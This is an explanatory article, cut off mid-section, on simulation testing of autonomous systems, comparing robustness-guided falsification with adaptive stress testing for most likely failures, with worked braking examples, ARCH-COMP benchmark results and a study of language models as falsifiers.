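# Most likely failures and worst-case counterexamples in simulation testing of autonomous systems

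## Disturbances, requirements and three questions a tester can ask

Simulation testing checks an autonomous system before it goes into service. Engineers run the control software in a computer model of its environment and look for runs in which the system breaks a requirement, such as a car touching the one ahead or two aircraft passing too close. They test cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial controllers this way because staging dangerous situations for real is slow, expensive and sometimes lethal.

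In a mature system, failures are rare. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that if one simulated encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, a tester who draws encounters at random needs billions of them to estimate that rate reliably. So testers use an algorithm to choose the simulated conditions and push them towards failure. Researchers disagree about what the algorithm should look for. Some want any failure within the permitted range of conditions. Others want the failure that is most likely under a probability model of those conditions, or a representative sample of all possible failures.

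### The closed loop and what disturbs it

The *system under test* is the controller or autonomous system being tested. In simulation it runs in a closed loop with an environment. At each time step the system receives observations and chooses an action, then the simulator computes how the environment changes and produces the next observations. Errors can therefore build on one another. A car that underestimates how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead brakes late and has to choose its next action with less room to stop. Requirements also concern the whole loop. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians, which nobody can check by examining the car alone.

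A *disturbance* is anything the environment does that the tester can choose, such as sensor error, wind, or the behaviour of other vehicles or pilots. Each run takes a sequence of disturbances, x = (x₁, …, x_T), called the *disturbance trajectory*. Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed, so that x alone determines what happens, and write the run as s = f(x), where s is the sequence of environment states and f is the simulator, including the system under test. If the simulator draws random numbers, the tester can control the seed, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) do in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The same seeds then give the same run, so an engineer can replay any failure the search finds.

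Even in small problems, a disturbance trajectory takes many numbers to describe. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmarks of a yearly competition for tools that search for failures. In one benchmark, the tool controls the throttle and brake of the first of five cars for 100 seconds. In the more constrained version, it can change both every 5 seconds, so a trajectory consists of 20 values for each pedal, or 40 numbers in all. Testing every combination of just ten settings per number would take 10⁴⁰ runs.

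The requirement, ψ in the notation of Corso and colleagues, is a statement that is either true or false of a run. Engineers often write it in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. The survey gives the example that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Simulation suits rules like this, that something bad must never happen, because a single run can refute them. A requirement that something good eventually happens, with no deadline, is harder to refute, because any simulation stops after a finite time and the good thing might have happened later. If the requirement has a deadline, such as the car reaching its goal within 100 seconds, one run can refute it. A disturbance trajectory that makes the system violate its requirement is a *counterexample*.

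Testers can specify which disturbances may occur in two ways. *Input bounds* set a range for each disturbance and treat every value in it as equally admissible. In the competition's automatic transmission benchmark, the throttle may take any value from 0 to 100 and the brake any value from 0 to 325, and the rules allow both to be applied at once. A *disturbance model* is a probability distribution p(x) over disturbance trajectories, under which a light gust is more likely than a violent one.

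Modellers get p(x) from data, or from expert judgement when there is too little data, as there may be for a new type of aircraft. Aviation has well-developed examples called encounter models, which describe how aircraft behave when they come near each other. Katz and colleagues recount that researchers built the generation of models before ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Encounter models often consist of two Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them. One network generates the starting states of the two aircraft, and the other moves them forward step by step. The dependencies keep the combinations realistic. For example, aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes, so the model should produce few slow aircraft there.

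### Why testers search instead of proving

Ideally an engineer would prove that no disturbance can cause a violation, which is the aim of formal verification. The engineer describes the system as a mathematical model, and a program either checks every behaviour of the model or constructs a proof about it. This works in some cases. Katz and colleagues describe a neural network that compresses the decision table of ACAS X and became one of the first test cases for neural network verification. A verifier can check, for example, that the network always advises the pilot to go up when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below. But this property covers only single advisories. To show that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, with a slow pilot and a noisy altitude reading, an engineer has to analyse the whole loop.

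Proofs about the loop are harder for large systems. Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods are difficult to apply to large and complex state spaces, and that users often simplify the model or check only parts of the system. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that verifiers could analyse the weights of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large.

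Many controllers mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a gearbox that changes gear, and the standard mathematical model of such a system is a hybrid automaton. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that verifying hybrid automata is in general undecidable, even for simple safety requirements. This means that no algorithm can, for every such system, finish and report whether the system ever enters a bad state. The best formal tools of the time could not handle even the paper's small example, an automatic transmission model with 69 blocks and two continuous state variables (vehicle speed and engine speed), because of its look-up tables and input-dependent switching.

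Sometimes the tester has no access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues received the collision avoidance system they were testing as a software binary and could not see its internal state.

The tester therefore makes the *black-box assumption*, relying only on being able to run the system and observe the result. Corso and colleagues apply the term "black box" both to systems whose workings are unknown and to systems too complex to reason about, so a large neural network can count as one even when the tester has all its weights. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) explains that the stochastic optimisation used in falsification typically makes no use of a model's internal structure, so opaque components are not a problem. The 2025 competition includes a neural network that positions a levitating magnet and a recurrent network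 that controls a steam condenser, and the tools test both by simulating them.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that a system is safe, and a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab lists how confident anyone can be in that case as an open problem. Formal proofs also have limits, since they hold under the assumptions of the model. A simulator may miss some of the complexity of real operations, so a failure found in simulation may not occur in the real system. For this reason, the developers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant for large aircraft, also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to update and validate their simulation tools.

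### Three questions about the failures

Let F be the set of disturbance trajectories x for which the run f(x) violates ψ. Corso and colleagues define three tasks, which correspond to three questions a tester can ask about F.

The tester may want to know whether the system can fail at all, and to see a case of it. This is *falsification*:

find any x in F.

In practice the search stays within the input bounds and usually minimises *robustness*, a signed number computed from an STL requirement and a run. Robustness is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, and its size shows by how much.

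Or the tester may want the failure that the disturbance model ranks highest, the *most likely failure*:

maximise p(x) over all x in F.

Disturbances usually take continuous values, so p(x) is a probability density. Any exact trajectory has probability zero, and the density serves only to rank trajectories. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure with reinforcement learning or tree search.

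Finally, the tester may want to know how often the system will fail. The *failure probability* is

P(fail) = ∫ 1[x ∈ F] p(x) dx,

where 1[x ∈ F] equals 1 if x leads to a violation and 0 if it does not. The integral adds up the density over every failing trajectory, and testers estimate it by sampling. Close to it stands the *failure distribution*, the disturbance model restricted to F and rescaled so that it sums to one; samples from it show what failures look like in their natural proportions.

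A made-up example shows how the three answers differ. Suppose a system can meet only five disturbance trajectories, with probabilities 0.80, 0.14, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and that it fails on the last three. Falsification may return any of those three. The most likely failure is the trajectory with probability 0.03, and the failure probability is 0.06. If an engineer repairs the system so that it survives the 0.03 trajectory and changes nothing else, it still fails on the other two, with a total probability of 0.03. If someone disputes the five probabilities, the falsification result still holds, but the tester has to recalculate the failure probability, and a different trajectory may turn out to be the most likely failure.

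The definitions also describe ideal answers that a search with a limited budget may not find. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that F is empty. A search for the most likely failure returns the most likely one it found, but a more likely one may exist.

### Where the approaches come from

Falsification by robustness grew out of research on hybrid systems, where the undecidability result had created a need for methods that would still work on industrial models. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Falsification of Temporal Properties*, extended robustness to the runs of hybrid systems and reported that a search guided by it falsified requirements more consistently than uniform random sampling. *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) explains how this approach replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a violating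 run exists with the optimisation problem of finding the run with the smallest robustness. Abbas and colleagues implemented the method in S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox on which some of the tools in the 2025 competition still build. They define the possible inputs as a bounded set and attach no probabilities to them.

The search for the most likely failure came from aircraft collision avoidance. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. At the start of the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting the development of a successor, ACAS X. Unusually, the people who had to validate it already had a disturbance model, because their field had been building encounter models from radar data since the 1980s. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues,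 2015) set out a method that looks for the most likely path to an event and needs only a simulator of the system.

Lee and colleagues wrote in 2018 that existing falsification algorithms search for the failure with the lowest robustness, while theirs searches for the most likely failure under a disturbance model. This description of falsification is slightly too strict in practice, because tools typically stop at the first input that violates the requirement, however small the violation, according to Khandait and colleagues.

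### A braking example

A small case with numbers makes the three questions concrete. A car follows another car, the lead car brakes, and the controller of the following car has to brake in time. The smallest gap between the two during the manoeuvre, in metres, is

g = 12 − 3b − 2a.

Here b is the error in the measured closing speed, in metres per second, and is positive when the sensor reads too low. The lead car's extra braking, a, is in metres per second squared. It is positive when the lead car brakes harder than the controller expects and negative when it brakes more gently. With no error and no extra braking, the gap never falls below 12 metres. Each metre per second added to b lowers this minimum by 3 metres, and each metre per second squared added to a lowers it by 2 metres.

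The requirement is that g stays above 0. Both disturbances are constant throughout the manoeuvre, so the disturbance trajectory reduces to a pair, x = (b, a), and the formula for g replaces the simulator. A real simulator would rarely give a linear relation like this one, but it lets readers check answers by hand.

For falsification, the tester sets the input bounds |b| ≤ 3 and |a| ≤ 6. All pairs within these bounds are equally admissible, whether they combine a perfect sensor with a lead car that brakes as expected or the largest sensor error with the hardest braking.

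The disturbance model treats b and a as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2. Its density is

p(b, a) = (1/4π) · exp(−b²/2 − a²/8),

which is highest at b = 0, a = 0 and falls off in every direction. The input bounds lie three standard deviations out on each side. The model still gives about half a percent of its probability to pairs outside them, which a falsification search within these bounds will never try.

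## The case for finding any violation by minimising robustness

Engineers usually write a requirement to cover every input a system may receive. In the ARCH-COMP competition's automatic transmission benchmark, one requirement is that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake. If a single admissible sequence of pedal positions takes the car to 121, the requirement is false, however rarely a driver would press the pedals that way. People who favour falsification argue that a tester can therefore refute such a requirement by finding one violation, without any probability model.

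Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, define the problem using only a temporal formula and a model that turns input signals into output signals. The task is to find an input signal whose output violates the formula. They present the method as a tool for model-based development, in which engineers simulate and revise a design many times before they run costly physical tests. At that stage, engineers may have no recordings of the disturbances the product will meet, so a probability distribution over them would be a guess. Input bounds are easier to supply, although they are also assumptions.

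A counterexample is also easy to check, because anyone who has the simulator can replay it. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that participants submit the input signals they found, and a validation program checks that each signal stays within its range, that it violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. The organisers could not confirm some counterexamples from FalCAuN, a tool that looks at signals only at discrete moments, because a signal can satisfy a requirement between two of those moments. In another case, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the validator rejected inputs that were below this limit but so close to it that the export file rounded them to 61.2.

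### Scoring a run

A plain verdict gives a search no direction. A car that stops 20 metres behind the one ahead passes the test, and so does a car that stops a hand's width behind it, although the latter run came much closer to a collision. Robustness replaces the verdict with a margin. Its rules follow the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
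|---|---|
| h ≥ 0, a condition on the signals | the value of h at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always φ, within a time window | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ in the window |
| eventually φ, within a time window | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ in the window |

Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, point out that under these rules the sign of a nonzero score always matches the pass-or-fail verdict. A score of 0 is inconclusive.

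In the braking example with b = 1 and a = 1.5, the smallest gap is 12 − 3 − 3 = 6 metres. Suppose the simulator records the gap once a second, from 0 to 4 seconds, as 20, 13, 8, 6 and 7 metres. The score for "gap ≥ 0" at each moment is the gap itself, and the score for "always gap ≥ 0" is the smallest of these, 6. Suppose the gap must also be back to 10 metres at some moment between 3 and 4 seconds. The condition "gap ≥ 10" scores 6 − 10 = −4 at 3 seconds and 7 − 10 = −3 at 4 seconds. "Eventually" takes the larger score, −3, which means the car fell 3 metres short of restoring the gap. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives min(6, −3) = −3, so the run violates the combined requirement. Joining them with "or" gives max(6, −3) = 6.

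The braking example requires the gap to stay above 0 at all times. Robustness is the same whether the requirement is "above" or "at or above", so a run's score is its smallest gap, g.

The remaining operator is "until". "φ₁ until φ₂" means that φ₂ must hold at some moment in the window and that φ₁ must hold up to then. Each moment in the window is scored as the smaller of φ₂'s score at that moment and φ₁'s lowest score on the way there, and the robustness is the highest of these results. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) works through a signal with the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The signal must stay at or above 0 until some moment between 4 and 9 seconds when it is below 10. At 5 seconds the value 11 is too high by 1, so the result is −1. At 7 seconds the value −2 is below 10 by 12, and the earlier values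 were above 0 by at least 3, so the result is 3. The robustness is therefore 3, and the signal passes.

This result depends on whether φ₁ must hold at the moment of the switch. Koll and colleagues require it to hold only before the switch. Other researchers require it at that moment as well, so the −2 at 7 seconds counts, the score falls to −1, and the same signal fails. A counterexample refutes the formula under a particular reading, so an engineer who receives one from another team's tool has to know which reading the tool uses.

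### The search loop

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the whole loop with the 120 speed limit. An input signal has a value at every instant, which is too much to search over, so the tester first reduces it to a few numbers. Here seven values set the throttle and three set the brake, at even intervals over 50 seconds, and a smooth curve fills in the rest. A candidate input is a list of ten numbers, each within its bounds. The simulator runs the car with this input, and a monitor computes the robustness, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. An optimiser uses the scores so far to propose the next ten numbers. The loop ends when a score is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

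The score guides the search by measuring how close each candidate comes to a violation. With the brake off and full throttle at only the first three points, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds and scores about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, scores about −0.2 and violates the requirement. A yes-or-no test would give the first candidate the same result as a car that never moved.

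In the competition, uniform random sampling never broke this limit in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. Breaking it requires the ten numbers to be close to one corner of the permitted range, and random draws seldom are.

Different tools use different optimisers. Simulated annealing moves to nearby inputs with lower scores, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the input that looks most promising. An evolution strategy samples a group of candidates, then samples the next group closer to the best of them. Newer tools build on S-TaLiRo and on Breach, a toolbox of about the same age.

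### The first violation or the lowest score

A tester minimising robustness can stop at the first negative score, as competition tools typically do, or continue until the score will not fall any further, which Lee and colleagues describe as the aim of falsification. Ernst and colleagues define the general problem as a full minimisation whose result must be negative, but their algorithm stops as soon as it finds a violation. Tools that stop early use low robustness to guide the search and accept any negative score.

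The braking example shows the difference, with g = 12 − 3b − 2a, |b| ≤ 3 and |a| ≤ 6. Suppose the optimiser starts with no disturbance, where the score is 12. It tries b = 1, a = 2 and gets 12 − 3 − 4 = 5. It then tries b = 2, a = 4 and gets 12 − 6 − 8 = −2. This is a collision, so the optimiser stops and the tester can begin debugging.

If the search continues, every increase in b or a lowers the score further, until both reach their bounds. The lowest score is g = 12 − 9 − 12 = −9, at b = 3 and a = 6, where the sensor error and the lead car's braking are both as large as the bounds allow.

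The violating pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 6), (3, 1.5) and (3, 6). It covers about 9% of the permitted rectangle, so a tester who draws pairs at random will hit it after about eleven tries on average. A search that stops early may return any point of this triangle, depending on its starting point and optimiser, while a search for the minimum always returns the same corner. That corner moves with the bounds. If the tester allowed a to reach 8, the minimum would be −13. The lowest score also shows how badly the system can fail within the bounds, but the violation at −2 was already a complete refutation. A tester who finds the corner absurd can tighten the bounds or filter out such inputs.

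### Where the search breaks down

In the braking example, every step towards the corner lowers the score, but this rarely happens in real simulators. Ernst and colleagues call robustness a heuristic score. Its sign reliably indicates whether a run violates the requirement, but searching for lower scores may not lead to a violation.

One reason is that taking minima and maxima discards most of a run. In the five-second run above, the gap at 2 seconds could shrink from 8 metres to 6.5 and the score would stay at 6, because only the worst moment counts. Signals that jump between fixed values make this worse. Four of the transmission requirements forbid the gearbox to leave a gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. A gear is either engaged or not, so most changes to the throttle leave the score unchanged.

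Akazaki and Hasuo address a related loss of information, about time. Suppose an airbag must open within 10 milliseconds. Under the standard rules, an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond gets the same score as one that opens after 9.99 milliseconds, so the score doesn't guide the optimiser towards inputs that delay the airbag. They add an "averaged" version of "eventually", which averages the best score so far over the whole window. If an open airbag counts as 1, the early one scores 0.9 and the late one 0.001. An optimiser can now push the opening time towards the deadline and past it. The new score combines space robustness, the usual margin in the signal's value, with time robustness, a margin in time. In their experiments with S-TaLiRo, the refined formulas made the search several times faster on some benchmarks, and on a few the search succeeded only with them. The gains were limited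 to certain kinds of requirement, and someone has to rewrite the formula first.

Another problem arises when a formula mixes signals with different units. One transmission requirement states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. This is the same as "the engine reaches 3,000 at some point, or the speed stays below 35". Suppose the engine peaks at 4,000 and the speed at 30. The engine part scores 1,000 and the speed part scores 5. The overall score is the larger of the two, 1,000, because the parts are joined by "or". If the optimiser finds an input that raises the peak speed to 34 but leaves the engine peak unchanged, the speed part drops to 1 but the overall score stays at 1,000, so it does not reflect the search's progress.

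The signals can be rescaled by hand, but someone has to choose the scales. ForeSee, one of the competition tools, avoids comparing the signals. It computes a numerical score for only one part of the formula at a time and checks whether the other parts are true or false. In the example, it could follow the speed score while checking that the engine stays below 3,000. Nobody knows beforehand which part is best to follow, so ForeSee treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among several slot machines. It arranges the parts of the formula as a tree, tries a branch by running a short optimisation on it, and then uses a bandit rule to choose the next one. The rule favours branches that have done well, with a bonus for those seldom tried.

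A downhill search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the input raises the score although a violation exists far away. Random jumps help, and most optimisers include some. Ernst and colleagues instead use a tree search that builds the input one time segment at a time. It favours long segments with every input at its minimum or maximum, and moves on to finer values as it exhausts the coarse ones. They chose this order because simple, extreme inputs either solve typical falsification problems at once or need only small changes. At each step the search randomly either tries a new segment or returns to one it has already tried, which may be the one with the lowest score so far. It also abandons a partial input once no continuation could violate the requirement, for instance after a deadline has passed. In the braking example, the coarsest candidates are the four corners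 of the rectangle, and one of them is the collision at −9.

Finally, simulations can be slow, and ARIsTEO is built for models that take hours to run once. It uses a few real simulations to learn a fast approximation of the system, a *surrogate model*, and searches that for violations. It then replays each violation on the real model. If the violation is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the surrogate and searches again. FlexiFal does the same with a decision tree that predicts robustness from the input. FReaK learns an approximation of the dynamics that is linear in transformed variables, so a solver can directly compute the trajectory with the lowest robustness. FReaK then runs the input that produces it on the real system. The lowest score on the approximation determines which simulation to run next, but the search still stops at the first real violation.

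### What the competition results show

The yearly competition is the best public test of these methods. Each tool gets ten attempts to find a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers count the successful attempts and average the number of simulations they took, with uniform random sampling as a baseline. They do not compare running times, because the teams use their own machines.

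Eight tools took part in 2026. One newcomer, CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses the input during the run, and rewards it for behaviour that contributes to a violation. Another, GLLMPro, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to generate candidate inputs. The table shows their results next to those of random sampling and ForeSee, on inputs that may change only at fixed intervals. Each cell shows the number of successful attempts out of ten and the average number of simulations.

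| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in third gear for 2.5 s after entering it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after entering it | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161) |
| If engine stays below 3,000, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) |
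| Spacing rule for five cars in a row (CC5) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) |

How much a guided search helps depends on the requirement. It is pointless for the third-gear requirement, which a random input violates almost at once, but essential for the speed limit. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner for 2026 because no tool consistently beats the others and several teams did not attempt every requirement.

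The averages leave out failed attempts, so a tool that succeeds rarely but quickly looks better than it should. Some entries also use more than robustness. ATheNA combines the robustness score with hints that its developers wrote after reverse-engineering each model. For two of the gear requirements they gave robustness a weight of zero, and for one of these the hint steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. Such results support the use of expert knowledge of the model more than they support minimising robustness.

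A year earlier, FReaK broke the 120 limit with freely shaped inputs in all ten attempts, after 4.8 simulations on average, while random sampling and several other tools never did. It was also the only tool in Khandait and colleagues' 2025 results to break a pressure requirement on a steam condenser with freely shaped inputs, again in all ten attempts, after about 45 simulations each. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool broke the steam condenser requirement that year. A tester with only the 2026 tools might have concluded that the condenser was safe, even though FReaK had found a counterexample the year before.

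No tool found a violation in SB2, a synthetic model, in either year. The results cannot show whether the model's requirement always holds or the searches are too weak.

The organisers want tools to attach a guarantee to such negative results, and Part-X is the only method that attempts this. It divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the space violates the requirement. For the 120 limit, its upper bound was about 0.07%, which is consistent with random sampling failing to find a violation. But on the constrained inputs, it reported an upper bound of zero for the second-gear requirement even though it found violations in all ten attempts. Khandait and colleagues publish these figures without analysing them in depth. Even a correct figure would be a share of the permitted space, with every input counted equally, rather than a probability of failure in use.

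### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro broke the speed limit with its first simulation in every attempt. A numerical optimiser could do this only by luck, since it has no information before it sees a score, whereas a language model can use the meanings of words such as "throttle" and "speed" to choose its first input.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this advantage directly. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten candidates, each with its score, some output values, and the moment that determined the score. The model outputs one new candidate, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats.

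LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, made ten attempts at each of 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 100 simulations instead of 1,500 to save money. Tools were ranked by the number of successful attempts and then by the average number of simulations. Compared with the best 2025 result for each requirement, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14, including two ties. On six of those, it found a violation in the first simulation in all ten attempts.

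To find where the gain came from, the test was repeated without the extra information on a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. When the prompt held only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the 120 limit and failed once in ten attempts. With the formula and signal names added, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. An open model, whose reasoning could be read, immediately wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

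The advantage disappears where names do not help. LLM-Falsifier never broke two of the gear requirements or the steam condenser requirement. On a neural network controller, it broke the ordinary version of a requirement in only one of ten attempts and never broke a looser version, which is harder to violate because it tolerates a larger position error. GLLMPro needed more simulations than random sampling on several requirements, including those for the fourth gear and the five cars (see the table).

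Some of the study's comparisons are weaker than they look. Its table lists zero successes for random sampling on four requirements, but according to the 2025 competition report, nobody had tested random sampling on those requirements with those inputs. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them or their solutions during training, which the study does not discuss among its limitations. The test with and without names makes memorisation less likely to be the whole explanation for the speed limit result, since pressing the throttle is an obvious idea. However, the names could also help a model recognise a familiar benchmark. A fairer test would use new benchmark models with realistic signal names.

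The other limit is speed. On the transmission benchmark, gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per candidate. If a simulation takes a fraction of a second, a classical optimiser can try hundreds of inputs in that time. For the hour-long simulations that ARIsTEO was designed for, 82 seconds is a short time to spend on a good first guess.

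## The case for finding the most likely failure

On an open road, a tester can almost always produce a collision. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test car's lane too late for any controller to avoid it. A falsification search whose input bounds permit the swerve may well return it. That collision is a genuine counterexample, but the engineers already knew it was possible and cannot design it away. They would learn more from the most likely collision. Lee and colleagues use the swerving car to argue that a search should look for likely failures.

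Narrowing the input bounds solves only part of the problem. A tester could prevent the other car from leaving its lane, but real cars drift over the line, and a controller should be able to handle a small drift. Bounds can only permit or forbid a disturbance, but a disturbance model can rate a drift of 20 centimetres as common, a drift of a metre as unusual and a full swerve as very rare. The search can then favour the collision that requires the least unusual behaviour.

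Preventing failures also has drawbacks. The designers of a collision avoidance system could make it react earlier, in case one aircraft suddenly dives towards another, but it would then alert pilots in many harmless encounters. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often pilots make such dives, and a counterexample without a probability does not help the designers decide.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two benefits of knowing the most likely failure. First, it bounds the probability of every other failure, since none is more likely. If the most likely collision requires a combination of disturbances whose probability engineers regard as negligible, then every other single collision is at least as unlikely, although the probabilities of a great many unlikely failures may still add up. Second, the search uncovers ways the system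 fails, so that engineers can fix them.

### The objective

Adaptive stress testing treats a run as a sequence of choices. Let sₜ be the state of the whole simulator at step t, system and environment together, and let xₜ be the disturbance at that step. The disturbance model gives xₜ a density p(xₜ | sₜ), which may depend on the state. A pilot who is already turning, for instance, may be more likely to turn further than a pilot who is flying straight. Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances are otherwise independent from one step to the next. The density of the whole trajectory is then a product, and the objective is to

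maximise p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure.

The product of many small densities is awkward to handle. Fifty steps with a density of 0.5 each give about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The method therefore adds the logarithms of the densities, which gives −34.7 for the same fifty steps. Because ln(uv) = ln u + ln v and the logarithm rises with its argument, the trajectory with the largest sum of logs also has the largest product. For example, a trajectory with step densities 0.3 and 0.4 ranks above one with 0.5 and 0.2 by both product (0.12 against 0.10) and log sum (−2.12 against −2.30). The sum also suits a search that learns step by step, because each disturbance adds its own term as soon as it happens.

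### The smallest disturbance that causes a failure

For normally distributed disturbances, the objective has a simple geometric meaning. Suppose a trajectory consists of n independent normal values with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ that do not depend on the state. Then

ln p(x) = constant − ½ · Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)².

Each bracket is the number of standard deviations between a value and its mean. The sum of their squares is the squared distance between the trajectory and the expected one, measured in standard deviations. The search maximizes ln p(x) by minimizing this distance, so the most likely failure is the smallest disturbance, by this measure, that causes a failure.

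The most likely failure also lies on the edge of the failure region, unless the system fails with no disturbance at all. At any point inside the region, shrinking the disturbance slightly would still produce a failure, and a more likely one.

The braking example has an exact solution. The smallest gap is g = 12 − 3b − 2a, and the standard deviations are 1 for the sensor error b and 2 for the extra braking a. Measured in standard deviations, the two disturbances are u = b and v = a/2. The gap is then 12 − 3u − 4v, so the cars touch when 3u + 4v reaches 12. The line 3u + 4v = 12 is 12/√(3² + 4²) = 2.4 from the origin, where both disturbances are zero. The nearest point on it is in the direction (3, 4), at u = 2.4 × 3/5 = 1.44 and v = 2.4 × 4/5 = 1.92. In the original units, b = 1.44 metres per second and a = 3.84 metres per second squared. These values give 3 × 1.44 + 2 × 3.84 = 12, which confirms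 that the gap is zero.

| Disturbance | b | a | Smallest gap | Distance in standard deviations | Density compared with the most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 18 times higher |
| Most likely failure | 1.44 | 3.84 | 0 | 2.4 | – |
| Collision where the earlier falsification search stopped | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2.83 | 3 times lower |
| Lead car's braking alone | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 times lower |
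| Lowest robustness within the bounds | 3 | 6 | −9 | 4.24 | 455 times lower |

The last figure comes from comparing exp(−2.4²/2) = exp(−2.88) with exp(−(3² + 3²)/2) = exp(−9). The ratio is exp(6.12), or about 455.

In the most likely failure, the sensor reads moderately low while the lead car brakes moderately hard. Either disturbance alone must be larger to cause a collision, at 3 standard deviations for the braking or 4 for the sensor error. An engineer who tests one disturbance at a time would therefore overestimate how far conditions must stray from normal to cause a collision. The corner that minimises robustness also combines the two disturbances, but in amounts that are far less likely under the model.

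### From objective to reward

A tester can solve the problem on paper when there are only two disturbances. For problems with hundreds, adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent repeatedly chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximize the total reward. In this case, the agent controls the environment by choosing the disturbances, while the system under test stays fixed and responds as it would in service.

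Lee and colleagues define the reward as follows:

- at each step before the end of the run, ln p(xₜ | sₜ);
- at the end, if the run has failed, a constant event reward R, which is zero or more;
- at the end, if the run has not failed, −d, where d is the miss distance.

The miss distance d can be any measure of how close a run came to failing. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the distance between them at their closest point. A tester without such a measure can replace −d with a large negative constant, but d speeds up the search considerably because it lets the agent distinguish between two runs that both ended safely. Robustness serves the same purpose in falsification.

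A failed run's total is its log-likelihood plus R, and a safe run's total is its log-likelihood minus d. R is the same for every failure, however bad, so once the agent has found a failure, it can raise its total only by finding a more likely one. An optimiser that keeps minimising robustness instead goes on to find worse collisions.

Koren and colleagues' 2020 version gives a reward of 0 for a failure and subtracts a large constant, α, if a run ends without one. It also allows optional terms to guide the search. For a car at a pedestrian crossing, one such term penalises the final distance between car and pedestrian, so that early in training the agent learns to walk the pedestrian towards the car. The printed formula appears to have a sign error that matters for implementation. It subtracts a term "proportional to log P(a)" at each step, which taken literally would reward unlikely disturbances,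 but the surrounding explanation makes clear that the intention is to penalise them.

### When the best score belongs to a safe run

Koren and colleagues write that even a highly unlikely failure scores better than a run without a failure. If this is true, the agent with the highest total has found the most likely failure. Whether it is true depends on the size of the penalty.

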